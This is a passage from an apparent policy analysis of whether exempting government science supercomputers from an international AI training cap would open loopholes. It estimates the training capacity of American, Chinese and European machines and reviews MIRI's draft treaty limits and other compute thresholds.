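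The importance of the exempt machines would also depend on how many other clusters inspectors found. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 percent. If inspectors missed even a few of the sites outside the database, a government might prefer to train at one of them rather than on a famous supercomputer.

### How long a run is worth continuing

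A training run of two or three years on El Capitan looks harmless mainly because nobody would do it now. A team that starts later can use better methods and chips and overtake one that started earlier. For this reason, Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months.

The logic fits in one formula. Suppose a team has a fixed deadline, and that progress makes each month of training more productive by a factor *g* per year. Starting earlier gives the team more months, but it has to use older methods for all of them. The best length is

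longest sensible run = 1 year ÷ ln(*g*)

The institute estimates, at the median, that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware performance for the same money improves by a factor of 1.35. Together these give *g* = 4.05 and a run of 8.6 months, which matches the institute's median result. In that time, at the fast end, Frontier could do about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, Aurora 2.2 × 10^26 and El Capitan 2.7 × 10^26.

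An agreement would change *g*. A team restricted to El Capitan can't switch to newer chips, so only the algorithms count, and the limit rises to 11 months. If the agreement also slowed research until algorithms improved by only 1.5 times a year, the limit would be about 30 months. El Capitan could do roughly 9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, almost as much as GPT-6 Astra took. The better a cap works at slowing everyone else, the more patience pays on an exempt machine. (Long runs also carry a greater risk of discovery, which the formula ignores.)

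### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability each year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 2 to 6. The table applies this to a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, and shows how many days El Capitan would need to train an equally capable one at 30 percent utilisation.

| Years of further progress | 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 times a year |
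|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 492 | 492 | 492 |
| 1 | 246 | 164 | 82 |
| 2 | 123 | 55 | 14 |
| 3 | 61 | 18 | 2 |

In three years, by the median estimate, a run that now takes 16 months would take less than three weeks. Negotiators who exempted the machine because it was too slow would have to reconsider that decision almost every year. backslashN has this worry about compute limits in general, because if companies already train leading models with 10^26 FLOP or less, unmonitored hardware may soon be enough.

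A cap would probably lower these rates, which come from a period of very heavy spending on experiments. Companies test many training recipes at small scale before they commit to a large run, as Transformer describes. With less hardware for experiments, they would find fewer improvements.

An exempt machine could supply some of that hardware. El Capitan can do 10^22 FLOP in about 14 minutes, so it could run a hundred experiments of that size every day, each far below the illustrative training cap. It could do only one and a half training runs the size of GPT-4 in a month. The largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 in the same time, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

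### Starting from an open-weight model

A government can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters, and post-train it instead of training a model from scratch. The government then does not have to supply the compute used to train the original model.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. The previous version, GLM-5.2, uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. El Capitan could repeat that pretraining in about a week, though this is unnecessary because the parameters are public.

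Developers now do much of their post-training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Writing a token takes only the forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter in use, and training on it takes the usual 6. Suppose a team had a model the size of GLM-5.2 make 50 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, a trillion tokens altogether. The compute would be

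8 × (40 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a third of the illustrative training cap. Generation uses hardware less efficiently than training because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. If El Capitan generated text at 5 percent utilisation and trained at 30 percent, it would finish the whole job in about 17 hours. The job would take longer in practice, because the attempts come in rounds and the model often has to wait for a program to run or a test to finish.

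Post-training doesn't need a large part of the machine. At 14 bytes per parameter, the figure from the Frontier experiments, a model of this size needs about 10.4 terabytes of memory. That fits in 21 El Capitan nodes, or 83 H100-equivalents, not counting memory for intermediate results. Under a cluster cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents, many unmonitored clusters could also do post-training, though more slowly. An exemption therefore adds less to the risk from post-training than to the risk from large pretraining runs. An exascale machine would allow more post-training attempts, on more kinds of task, in the same number of weeks.

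El Capitan could also generate training data. At 5 percent utilisation, it could produce about 2 trillion tokens a day with a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token. In two weeks, it would generate about as much text as the 30 trillion tokens used in the first stage of MAI-Thinking-1. A smaller model trained on that text could learn a good deal from the larger one, though the text probably wouldn't be as useful as human writing. A training cap that counted only the computation used in training would omit the computation used to generate this data.

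### Joining several machines

At the fast end of their ranges, the three machines together would train at 25.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in seven and a half months and one of 10^27 FLOP in 15 months.

That assumes the three machines could work as one, which is hard given the links between laboratories. Consider a dense model with 400 billion parameters and a batch of 16 million tokens. Each step takes about 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which the three machines could do in 1.5 seconds. Exchanging the 800 gigabytes of gradients would then take 16 seconds over a connection of 50 gigabytes per second, a generous assumption, so the machines would be idle more than 90 percent of the time. If each site instead trained alone for a hundred steps between exchanges, communication would add only about a tenth to the running time, but the copies of the model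 would diverge between exchanges and might learn less from the same text.

Companies have the same problem, and *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, with Google's sites in Nebraska, Iowa and Ohio as examples. The companies' campuses use similar chips throughout, but a joint run at the laboratories would have to combine AMD and Intel hardware that runs at three different speeds. El Capitan is also on a classified network. Without it, Frontier and Aurora would need 12 weeks for 10^26 FLOP, only two weeks less than El Capitan alone.

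Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide among machines than pretraining. One machine can train the model while the others generate attempts and send back only text. A trillion tokens take up about 4 terabytes, which the same connection could carry in under two minutes. The training machine has to send out new parameters after each update, but the others can work with a slightly old copy. Negotiators who exempt several machines should therefore consider their combined capacity for post-training, even if a joint pretraining run looks impractical.

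### What stands in the way of using a whole machine

The most visible obstacle on Frontier and Aurora is the other users. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy Frontier for more than nine months and use about 67 million node-hours, as much as 67 average INCITE proposals. Hundreds of researchers, many of them abroad, would lose their allocations and ask why. On El Capitan, a run of that size would displace more than three months of weapons simulation, a serious loss for the NNSA. But the run would affect a small group of people with security clearances, and outsiders might never hear of it.

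Data is less of a problem for smaller runs. Apertus was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so an academic project can assemble enough text for a run of nearly 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP with a dense model of 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens. For a run that size, a government could ask companies for their data, repeat some of the text, or generate more.

Skilled people may be scarcer. The three laboratories have engineers who know the machines well, and the AuroraGPT and Mula teams have trained language models on one of them, but none of these groups has trained a model with 10^25 FLOP there. The methods companies use to get more out of 10^26 FLOP are mostly secret, and a team without them might need several times as much compute for the same result. However, an agreement that stopped private training would leave many of the people who know those methods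 looking for work.

Electricity would not be an obstacle, because the sites already have it. A run of 10^26 FLOP on El Capitan would use about 70 gigawatt-hours at the power the machine draws in the HPL benchmark. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $5 million, which is little for a government that has already paid for the machine. The run would not stand out in power-meter readings, because simulations use similar amounts of electricity.

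Age limits Frontier more than the other machines. Frontier delivers about 620 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Aurora 700 and El Capitan 1,480. Colossus 2 delivers roughly 1,180 by Epoch AI's figures, which use the site's power capacity rather than its actual power draw. El Capitan's energy efficiency is therefore still competitive, while Frontier uses about twice as much electricity as a new AI data centre for the same 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that started on Frontier in January 2027 would end in late 2030 at the earliest, when the machine would be more than seven years old and its parts increasingly likely to fail.

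A government could avoid several of these problems by using only part of a machine. A quarter of El Capitan's available nodes could do 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days at 30 percent utilisation, while weapons simulations continued on the rest. The run would probably also have fewer network problems than one using the full machine.

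## Other machines the same exemption would cover

Other governments that accepted an exemption for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan would want one for their own science machines, and the United States would want to extend the exemption to the machines it is building now. One of these, Solstice, would have nearly three times the training capacity of the three older machines combined. China's LineShine ranks first on TOP500, but it is probably no faster than Frontier at training.

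### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

*AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reports that Lux went live in November 2026 as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs, eight to a node. The laboratory gives each chip's FP8 speed as 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s but publishes no 16-bit figure. Like the MI300A, the chip is half as fast in 16 bits as in 8, so Lux has a 16-bit peak of about 10 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is two-thirds of Frontier's capacity and less than a quarter of El Capitan's.

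El Capitan is more than four times as fast as Lux in any single number format that both machines support for training. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters that Lux would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan. The closest one can get to that ratio is 2.4, by dividing Lux's 4-bit peak (40 × 10^18) by El Capitan's HPL-MxP score (16.7 × 10^18).

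When it announced Lux, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) gave the machine's purpose as "large-scale AI training and distributed inference." AMD paid part of the cost, and Oak Ridge operates the machine for the department. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. The other half are for AMD's own development work and for paying customers, public or private, who may keep their results to themselves.

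The smallest package a customer can buy is 175,000 node-hours over six months. At 30 percent utilisation, this is enough for

175,000 × 8 GPUs × 3,600 seconds × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.3 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The minimum purchase on Lux would cover almost four runs at the illustrative training cap of 10^24 FLOP. Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggests using it on either 400 nodes for 18 days or about 40 nodes continuously for six months. Forty nodes are about 800 H100-equivalents, which is below the illustrative cluster cap of 1,000. A customer who chose the slower option could therefore exceed the training cap without using a cluster large enough to need monitoring.

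Lux also shares a file system, Orion, with Frontier. Oak Ridge advertises this as a way to produce data by simulation on Frontier and use it to train models on Lux. The shared file system would also help someone evade the cap if only one of the machines were exempt. If Frontier were exempt, a team could train a model on Lux under inspection, stop just below the cap, and continue from the saved copy on Frontier. Moving the model would take little effort, since both machines read the same storage and run AMD's software.

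Discovery, Frontier's successor, is due in 2028. It will have four AMD MI430X GPUs per node, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Discovery, the game-changing successor to Frontier, is coming!* doesn't give the machine's size or speed, so its capacity in H100-equivalents is unknown. Its stated purposes include faster training of "AI models built for science". Discovery will cost about $500 million, according to heise online's *Supercomputers*, and AMD puts the combined private and public investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion.

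### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

Argonne's two planned machines are much more like commercial AI data centres. NVIDIA (2025) announced Equinox with 10,000 of its Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000, and gave their combined speed as 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", or 20 × 10^15 operations per second per GPU. A Blackwell chip reaches that speed only with 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Leaving out sparsity halves the speed, and so does each step from 4 bits to 8 and from 8 to 16. The 16-bit speed is therefore about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, the same as for Lux's chips. Equinox would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Aurora.

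The plan for Solstice has since grown. In NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, an account of an event in May 2026, company vice president Ian Buck said Solstice would have 100,000 next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs and reach 5,000 exaflops. He did not name the number format. Dividing by eight again would give about 630,000 H100-equivalents, but the true figure is probably lower because chipmakers have lately improved 4-bit speed more than 16-bit speed. Even if a Rubin GPU were no faster than a Blackwell one in 16 bits, Solstice would have 250,000 H100-equivalents.

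At that lower figure, with the usual 30 percent utilisation and 90 percent of the nodes, Solstice could do 10^26 FLOP in 17 days and 10^27 FLOP, roughly what GPT-6 Astra took, in under six months. El Capitan would need 2.7 years for 10^27 FLOP. If the exemption covered Solstice, exempt machines would no longer all be too slow for the largest training runs of 2026.

It is unclear when that could happen. Buck said engineers were already setting up Equinox, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both machines as "in the planning stages". NVIDIA originally expected Equinox in the first half of 2026. Solstice has no public completion date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes it as a 200-megawatt second phase, more than twice the combined power draw of Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan.

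Ownership is unclear too. Lockwood pointed out that it was unclear from the announcements who was paying for Solstice or what research it was for, and thought that Oracle would run Equinox as a cloud region inside Argonne's data centre. The first stage of Colossus 2, only slightly larger than the low estimate for Solstice, cost about $9 billion. If Solstice cost anything like that, private partners would probably pay much of it and expect computing time in return, as AMD does on Lux. The scope of an exemption for "government supercomputers" would then depend on whether a machine counts as the government's because of its owner, its operator or its location.

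The purpose of Solstice and Equinox is clearer. They will let researchers "develop and train new frontier models", according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy’s Largest AI Supercomputer*. Argonne has also announced three smaller NVIDIA systems, Tara, Minerva and Janus, to widen access to AI computing.

### Mission and Vision at Los Alamos

Mission and Vision, like El Capitan, will belong to the NNSA. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes them as HPE-built systems on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, for simulation and AI agents, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. It does not give the number of GPUs. Each Rubin GPU would count as at least 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a machine with 18,000 Rubin GPUs would match El Capitan.

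The table compares the new American machines with the three older ones.

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Date | Part of stated purpose | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 39,424 MI250X | 2023 | Open science | 15,300 |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max | 2025 | Open science, including AI | 27,100 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,416 MI300A | 2025 | Weapons simulation | 44,000 |
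| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000+ MI355X | November 2026 | AI training for science | about 10,000 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell | Planned for 2026 | Training frontier models | about 25,000 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Rubin | No date | Training frontier models | at least 250,000 |
| Mission, Vision | Los Alamos | Rubin, number unknown | 2027 and 2028 | Simulation and AI agents | unknown |
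| Discovery | Oak Ridge | MI430X, number unknown | 2028 | Simulation and training AI for science | unknown |

### The Genesis Mission makes AI part of the laboratories' work

The Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI to speed up research. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported its first large round of funding. In July 2026 the Department of Energy named 278 projects, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, put federal commitments to expanding the mission at more than $5 billion. The mission's consortium has over 340 members, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. Microsoft added $60 million, including $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers.

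The mission's official challenges include finding the causes of chronic disease and managing the power grid, but also accelerating the design of weapons systems. Foreign negotiators may therefore object to exempting the programme, even if they accept that a fusion model it trains is harmless.

An exemption could be based on the assumption that science machines rarely or never train AI. That was true enough of Frontier in 2023, but it is wrong for Lux, where AI training is a main purpose, and it would be wrong for Solstice from the first day. A rule that instead allowed AI training "for scientific purposes" would permit almost anything, because a general-purpose model that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments is a scientific instrument by the mission's own standards. Buck said that NVIDIA and the department were creating "all the same hardware, all the same software building blocks"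 that the major AI companies use.

Negotiators could not exempt all the older machines and still exclude every machine that serves the Genesis Mission, because Aurora is an older machine that already serves it. The division looks more plausible at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose *The Genesis Mission* names Lux and Discovery, but not Frontier, among the mission's core systems.

Much scientific AI would need no exemption from a training cap. Buck's example was an open NVIDIA model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then fine-tuned on 100,000 papers about fusion. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per paper, the physics papers contain 15 billion tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on them would take 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the illustrative cap. Compute from any earlier general training of the same model would have to count as well. The department's largest plans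 would need an exemption, because training a dense trillion-parameter model on just 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twelve times the cap.

### LineShine and China's unlisted machines

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, scored 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL, about 21 percent more than El Capitan. *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (James, 2026) reports that it has no GPUs. A treaty that counted only GPUs or accelerators would therefore leave out the world's top-ranked supercomputer.

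LineShine's LX2 processors have features that help with AI. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) lists built-in matrix units and high-bandwidth memory, and reports that the centre plans to combine supercomputing with AI. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) gives each LX2 304 active cores and the whole machine 13.79 million, with an FP64 peak of 2.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That works out to about 45,000 chips at 60 trillion FLOP/s each, not far below an H100's 67 trillion.

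LineShine's 16-bit speed has to be estimated indirectly, from its HPL-MxP benchmark score of 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The three American machines reached between 38 and 75 percent of their peak 16-bit speeds on that benchmark. If LineShine did too, its 16-bit peak is between 10.6 and 20.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 11,000 to 21,000 H100-equivalents.

The low end seems more likely. A processor that simply packs four 16-bit numbers into the space of one 64-bit number is four times as fast in 16 bits, which would give LineShine 11 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Its HPL-MxP score would then be 72 percent of peak, close to the 75 percent of Frontier, whose chips have the same fourfold ratio. But LineShine's matrix units could make it faster than this, so an American negotiator would be wise to plan for the high end. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take between three and six weeks on 90 percent of the machine at 30 percent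 utilisation.

A Chinese team would have to write or adapt training software for an unusual processor, which would add to its breakout time. But it would already know that very large jobs run on the machine. Ma reports that 22 applications have each used more than 10 million cores, nearly three-quarters of the total. The largest published test of language model training on Frontier used 42 percent of that system.

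Two other Chinese exascale machines have never appeared on TOP500. Morgan puts the peak FP64 performance of OceanLight, in Qingdao, at about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and that of Tianhe-3, in Guangzhou, at 2.05 × 10^18. Frontier's chips are four times as fast in 16 bits as in FP64, and El Capitan's are eight times as fast. If the Chinese chips fall in that range, OceanLight has 6,000 to 12,000 H100-equivalents and Tianhe-3 has 8,000 to 17,000. That range is a guess, and real training could be much slower. Morgan also strongly suspects that China has several more exascale machines it rarely talks about.

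### A high TOP500 rank can hide a low training speed

LineShine's HPL score is ten times that of Lux, which entered the list in 14th place with 0.221 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Yet the two machines probably have about the same 16-bit peak. Their HPL scores differ because a company that sells mainly to AI developers gives little of a chip's area to 64-bit circuits.

| Chip | Machine | FP64 speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | 16-bit speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | Ratio |
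|---|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 | LineShine | 60 | about 240 (estimate) | about 4 |
| MI250X | Frontier | 95.7 | 383 | 4 |
| MI300A | El Capitan | 122.6 | 981 | 8 |
| MI355X | Lux | 78 | about 2,500 | 32 |

AMD's MI355X is slower than the MI300A in FP64 but about 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit precision. If other chips follow this pattern, the TOP500 scores of new science machines will rise slowly while their training capacity grows quickly. Negotiators who used the list to decide which machines matter would overestimate the importance of LineShine and underestimate that of Solstice.

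### Europe's public machines

The European Union could also claim the exemption for its own machines. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is used for both simulation and AI. It reaches about 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL and has roughly 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. Each chip contains a GPU of the H100 generation, so JUPITER has around 24,000 H100-equivalents, more than Frontier.

LUMI-AI, planned for Kajaani in Finland, will be an AI machine from the start. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reported that the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and a consortium will split the cost of €387.8 million. It is the sixth contract in EuroHPC's AI Factory scheme, which gives start-ups and other small companies access to such machines. LUMI-AI will use the same GPU as Discovery, the MI430X, but one public body will call its machine an AI factory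 while the other calls its machine a science supercomputer. An exemption based on the label would reward public bodies for calling their machines science supercomputers.

Many smaller machines will follow. *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts their combined speed at up to 800 exaflops of "AI compute". That could mean 100,000 H100-equivalents if the figure is for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, or 400,000 if it is for 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

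### Why each side would judge the exemption by the other's machines

An exemption in an international agreement has to be reciprocal, at least among the major powers. Each government knows what its own machines are used for and how many scientists are waiting to use them. It doesn't know this about the other side's machines, so it will judge them by the fastest training run they could do. American officials may see El Capitan as a substitute for nuclear tests, but Chinese officials will see a classified machine with 44,000 H100-equivalents that could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in ten days.

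The totals depend heavily on which machines the exemption covers. The Chinese figures below use the ranges above.

| Machines covered | United States (H100-equivalents) | China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Exascale machines on TOP500 | 86,000 | 11,000–21,000 |
| The same, plus OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | 86,000 | 25,000–50,000 |
| All of these, plus Lux, Equinox and Solstice | at least 370,000 | 25,000–50,000 |

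On these numbers, China has more reason than the United States to object to a broad exemption, despite having the top-ranked machine. It could respond by asking for a limit on total exempt capacity or by building more, which would not take long. Ma quotes an official figure of 2,592 exaflops for China's AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. If that is a 16-bit figure, as such Chinese statistics usually are, it equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. Moving a tenth of that capacity into "science" centres would give China as much as Solstice's minimum.

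The United States would worry more that, if the exemption covered a class of machines, such as exascale supercomputers at public research centres, China could claim it for systems American officials did not know about. A closed list of named machines would avoid this, but China would have to declare OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and any others it wanted to keep using freely, after years of keeping them off the TOP500 ranking. The United States would have to decide whether that disclosure was worth leaving Solstice off its own list.

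## Writing an exemption and testing it for loopholes

The most complete draft of a treaty to limit AI training exempts no supercomputers. Negotiators could add an exemption in at least five ways. If they exempted machines by owner, declared use, hardware or job size, El Capitan could still finish a forbidden training run within days. A safer exemption would lift the limit on a machine's size but keep every training run on it under the training cap, though this works only if inspectors can see the runs.

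### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity until developers can build it safely. Article II sets the limits, Article IV applies them to training and Article V applies them to hardware.

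| Limit | Value | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training |
| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

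The training cap is the same as the illustrative one used so far, but the cluster cap is far below 1,000 H100-equivalents.

To get approval, the developer would have to submit all its training code and an estimate of the run's FLOP, and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list.

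Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, work together on a job, or have connections between their nodes that total more than 25 gigabits per second. The draft's examples of covered clusters range from three ordinary H100 servers in one building to "every supercomputer". The definition applies regardless of what the owner uses the machine for. Scher and colleagues wrote that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft covers any hardware that people can repurpose for AI. LineShine would almost certainly count, even though it has no GPUs.

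### Why the limits are so low

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training FLOP instead, which developers can estimate in advance and inspectors can check. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. It therefore sets the cap slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model. The margin allows for improvements in algorithms before an agreement takes effect.

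The post-training limit is lower because developers have already released the parameters of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A treaty cannot recall those models, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

The cluster limit has to be high enough that hobbyists don't exceed it by accident, and low enough that a small hidden cluster is of little use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. By the draft's estimate, these chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation.

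The draft bans all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that threshold in six months and 1,000 would reach it in twelve days. The objection that a cluster limit of 16 is needlessly strict is based instead on the largest models. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to produce an equally capable model.

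A better objection is that inspectors could not enforce the limit. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An unenforceable rule would mainly burden universities that declare their clusters honestly.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) later made the definition stricter by adding a memory test. Under this test, a cluster also counts if its accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. It takes 11 Frontier nodes or 5 El Capitan nodes to exceed the computing-speed limit, but only 3 nodes of either machine to exceed the memory limit, since each node has 512 gigabytes.

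### What the draft would mean for the three machines

The draft measures a cluster by adding up the data-sheet speeds of its chips. By that measure, Frontier is about 950 times the cluster limit, El Capitan 2,750 times, and Aurora nearly 3,400 times. Aurora would therefore count as the largest of the three, although its chips run at about half their nominal speed.

This would not stop simulation, because a large data centre can stay where it is, under the same owner, and run non-AI work as long as it accepts monitoring. AI research would change more. The completed AuroraGPT runs and the two full Mula runs all used between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, so each would have needed approval from both governments' inspectors. Huginn would also have needed approval and might have been refused, because it tested a new design and the list of approved methods is meant to keep new designs out. The draft would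 have banned Apertus outright, and it would also ban Argonne's planned 400-billion-parameter model.

Scientific models other than language models would also be affected. At the speed the AERIS weather model reached, Aurora passes 10^22 FLOP in 16 minutes and 10^24 FLOP in 27 hours.

Article IV lets the coalition's technical body authorise carve-outs for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can give presumed approval to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or allow larger ones under supervision. The United States and China can each veto it. A weather or fusion model would be a natural candidate. However, Article V has no equivalent carve-out for machines, so although Oak Ridge could get permission for a large climate model, it could not take Frontier out of the monitoring system.

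Under Article V, states should try not to house AI chips with other computer hardware, apart from supporting equipment, because a mixture is harder to check. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for a similar reason. Livermore cannot separate the two kinds of hardware on El Capitan, because every MI300A contains CPU cores and GPU dies in one package with shared memory. The laboratory could call the CPU cores supporting equipment, but simulation programs can also run calculations on them. Scher and colleagues concede that separation is not strictly necessary and may be more trouble than it is worth, so negotiators could waive this clause for El Capitan at little risk.

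### Higher caps in law and in other proposals

The damage an exemption could do depends on how high the cap is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits. MIRI's limits are the strictest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would ban training above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would ban it above 10^27 FLOP.

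Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but a developer who exceeds one may still train the model and takes on duties such as reporting or risk assessment. *Compute Thresholds*, an online overview, gives 10^25 FLOP for the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 for President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. Biden's order also required owners to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold. A later California law, signed in 2025, uses 10^26 FLOP.

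The table shows El Capitan's shortest time to reach each training limit and which of the three machines exceed each speed limit in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Rule or proposal | Training limit (FLOP) | El Capitan's time | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Machines above the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 1 day | 1.6 × 10^16 (monitoring) | All three |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 10 days | None | – |
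| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 10 days | None | – |
| US order of 2023 | 10^26 | 3.2 months | 10^20 (reporting) | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 2.7 years | 10^17 (licence), 10^19 (ban) | All three exceed both |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 2.7 years | 10^18 (licence), 10^20 (ban) | All three exceed the lower one |

No published language model run on Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan comes near the legal thresholds. Even Apertus used only two-thirds of the European one. El Capitan and Aurora come closer to the American speed threshold, because the order counted a machine's theoretical maximum in integer or floating-point operations. Frontier reaches only 0.15 × 10^20, and El Capitan reaches 0.87 × 10^20 in FP8. Aurora's chips can multiply 8-bit integers at nominally twice their BF16 speed, which puts the machine at 1.07 × 10^20, just over the threshold. Developers rarely train with 8-bit integers,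 so Argonne could have argued that this figure was irrelevant.

The EU AI Act already contains the kind of exemption a laboratory might ask for. It does not apply to AI developed solely for scientific research, or to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This makes sense in a law that mainly regulates products on the market, but in a treaty against dangerous training runs, the same wording would exempt some of the best-equipped developers.

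With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, exempting the three existing machines would do little harm at first, because they are too slow to reach the cap in a practical amount of time. But negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If they cut it threefold each year, it would fall to 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in three years, and El Capitan could reach that in about 36 days. MIRI's cap is low enough that the exemption would be a problem immediately.

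### The case for exempting science machines

The main argument for an exemption is that the United States might refuse to sign without one. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their security interests. On El Capitan, 14 minutes of training at full speed would be enough to require approval from a Chinese inspector inside a weapons laboratory. MIRI's draft also requires a facility to shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. That rule, if applied strictly to a classified machine, could end the simulations the United States uses in place of nuclear tests. China could raise the same objection over the exascale machines it has never listed.

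Past arms control inspections only partly support this argument. The United States and Russia carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, so foreign inspectors have been allowed near nuclear weapons before. But their job was to count and identify missiles, which did not require examining the computer programs used to design warheads.

The harm to open science would be smaller than the phrase "every supercomputer" suggests. Fusion and climate simulations could continue under monitoring. Researchers would lose time to paperwork and inspections, and some would lose AI projects, but most AI projects could proceed under the carve-outs in Article IV.

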